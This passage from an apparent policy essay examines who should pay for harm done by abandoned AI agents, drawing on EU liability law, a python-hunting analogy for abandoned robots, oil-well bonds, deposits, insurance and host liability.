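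If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, the EU directive allows member states to compensate victims through special funds, preferably without using public money. These funds would cover only the types of damage in the directive, so they would still not cover the €900.

The customer would be better protected if they had booked a package holiday, because EU law requires firms that sell packages to arrange protection that refunds customers if the firm fails. The customer wouldn't need to sue, and the agent's emails wouldn't affect the refund, because the firm had to pay for the protection while it was trading.

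### Stone and Stone's comparison with pythons

In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone apply the same idea to abandoned robots. They compare the robots to the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Florida Everglades. The snakes multiplied and have devastated native animals. Nobody knows who released the first ones, so Florida has nobody to sue, and even a rich culprit could not pay for the damage.

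Stone and Stone expect people to abandon robots in the same way when they move, die or go out of business. Their examples are a mower that keeps cutting the grass after its owner has left and a driverless taxi that pays for its own electricity with fares. Unlike a snake, a machine may not die of old age. Their article is about machines that affect the physical world, not software agents, and they acknowledge that abandoned AI is not yet causing noticeable harm.

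They propose controls at several stages of a risky robot's life:

- Governments would license its inventor, manufacturer and owner, and approve the design before sale.
- Each robot would carry a tag that leads to its registered owner.
- Some robots would need a kill switch, or parts that wear out, and abandoning a dangerous one could be a crime.
- The owner would pay a fee in advance, which would go to whoever captured the robot after its abandonment.
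- A separate bond or insurance policy would compensate the people it harmed.

A regulator could test whether a robot is abandoned by asking its last registered owner to give it an instruction. If the robot did not carry out the instruction in time, the regulator would treat it as abandoned. The regulator could check dangerous machines daily or even continuously. The census suggested earlier would use a milder version of this test, asking an operator to pause an agent for an hour.

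Bounties are harder to adapt to software. Since 2017 Florida has paid selected hunters by the hour to remove pythons, with bonuses from $50 for a python more than four feet long to $200 for destroying a nest. These hunters can recognise a python and remove it, but someone hunting software agents might have to break into somebody else's server to capture one, and could easily delete an agent that a business still needed. A dishonest hunter could also create agents, abandon them and collect the reward. Governments could reduce these risks by paying for confirmed reports to the host rather than for captures.

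Stone and Stone describe Florida as fighting a losing battle against pythons, partly because the state did not require owners to tag and sterilise their snakes and had no fund ready for escapes. But pythons breed, while most forgotten business agents do not copy themselves, so the failure of python hunting is weak evidence about whether outsiders could remove agents like the travel firm's.

Stone and Stone also suggest returning all or part of the fee to an owner who disposes of the robot properly. This may be the most useful proposal for software agents. Suppose the payment company held a €500 deposit from the travel firm and returned it once somebody revoked the agent's payment key. A liquidator has to collect whatever the firm is owed, so the deposit would give them a reason to find the agent. The deposit would also have to appear in the firm's accounts, where the liquidator would see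 it.

### What happened with oil-well bonds

Oil companies that drill on federal land in the United States have posted bonds for decades. Each company must promise to plug its wells and restore the site. The government can use the bond money if the company disappears first, leaving an "orphaned" well that may leak oil or methane.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that these bonds had averaged $2,122 per well in 2018. It estimated that cleaning up a well cost about $20,000 in a low-cost case and $145,000 in a high-cost one, so the average bond would have covered 11% of the first or 1.5% of the second. In 2021 Congress provided $4.7 billion of public money to deal with orphaned wells on federal, state, tribal and private land.

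The bonds were small partly because the government had not updated the minimum amounts since 1951 and 1960. A company could post $10,000 for one lease, or $25,000 for all its leases in a state. If it had 200 wells in the state, the larger bond came to $125 per well. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimums to $150,000 for one lease and $500,000 for a state. The same company's statewide bond would then come to $2,500 per well, still only an eighth of the cost of a cheap clean-up.

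A deposit scheme for agents could repeat both mistakes. If each company paid a single €1,000 deposit, a company running 500 agents would have only €2 at stake per agent. Deposits should therefore rise with inflation and with the number of agents that can move money or read sensitive records.

Every well eventually needs plugging, which is expensive. An agent, by contrast, may take an hour to shut down, but it can do thousands of euros of damage first, or none. A deposit is a good way to pay for the shutdown but a poor way to compensate victims, because a deposit big enough for the rare bad case would tie up money for every harmless agent.

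### Compulsory insurance

Insurance suits rare, large losses better because many operators share them. If, as in the earlier lease calculation, one agent in five loses its operator each year and an orphan does $5,000 of harm a year, the expected harm with a 90-day lease is $123 per agent per year. Without a lease, if an orphan runs for eight months on average, it is 0.2 × $5,000 × 8/12, or $667. An insurer that added nothing for its own costs could charge $544 less for an agent with a lease. That discount would reward careful operators without government inspections.

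An insurance policy has to outlast the operator if it is to cover harm by an abandoned agent. Many business liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so cover would end soon after a failed firm stopped paying. The operator would need to buy cover in advance for the months after a closure. Stone and Stone's bond avoids this problem because it belongs to the individual robot, not to its owner or maker.

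Insurers may not want to cover abandoned agents, because nobody has measured how often they cause harm, which makes a fair price hard to set. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Reed Smith advises companies to check their existing policies for exclusions before the EU rules take effect. Insurance can also fall short of the losses. When the travel company Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019, its German insurance covered only €110 million, far less than customers had lost, and the German government agreed to make up the difference.

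A fund like those for car accidents could compensate victims of agents whose operators can't be traced. Every EU country has a body, usually funded by insurers, that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. But EU law lets these bodies refuse most claims for property damage by an untraced car, because people could damage their own cars and blame an invented driver. The risk of fraud would be at least as high with agents, since most victims would be claiming lost money and the only evidence might be an email.

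### Should hosts and model providers pay instead?

A law could make the host or the model provider pay when the operator cannot. These companies can switch off the agent, they usually have money, and they could recover the cost by raising prices slightly. The EU directive already has a similar rule for shops and other distributors. A victim who cannot identify a responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it does not name that company or its own supplier within a month.

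A host could face the same choice between naming its customer and paying for the damage, which would give it a reason to keep customers' contact details up to date. This rule would not help when the host correctly names a company that has been dissolved.

Full back-up liability could also harm open development. Many people who publish open-weight models, like the volunteers who publish agent software, would probably stop if they were liable for every copy. Hosts might refuse hobbyists, or demand a deposit that a student could not afford. Anyone who wanted to avoid the rules could still run a model at home, so the burden would fall mostly on people who meant no harm.

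Making model providers liable could also lead them to monitor their customers, because their safest course would be to read customers' messages, keep them for years and demand proof of identity from everyone. The model provider would then store medical details and passport numbers from the travel firm's customers, who had never heard of it. EU law protects hosts from liability for customers' illegal material until they know about it, and bars governments from requiring them to monitor everything they store.

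A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. A host or model provider would pay only if it had received credible evidence of harm and failed to investigate or pause the agent within a few days. It would be liable only for damage after that deadline. People who only publish software or model files would be exempt, because they cannot pause the agent. A host or provider would not need to read anything until it received a complaint, and could then look at just the account involved.

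This rule would not have saved the customer's €900 unless somebody had complained about the emails while the bank still accepted disputes. It would protect the firm's other customers, who still had time to dispute their payments. If an agent ran on a local model in a dead owner's house, there would be no host or model provider to notify, and its victims would need a fund like the ones that compensate people hit by untraced drivers.
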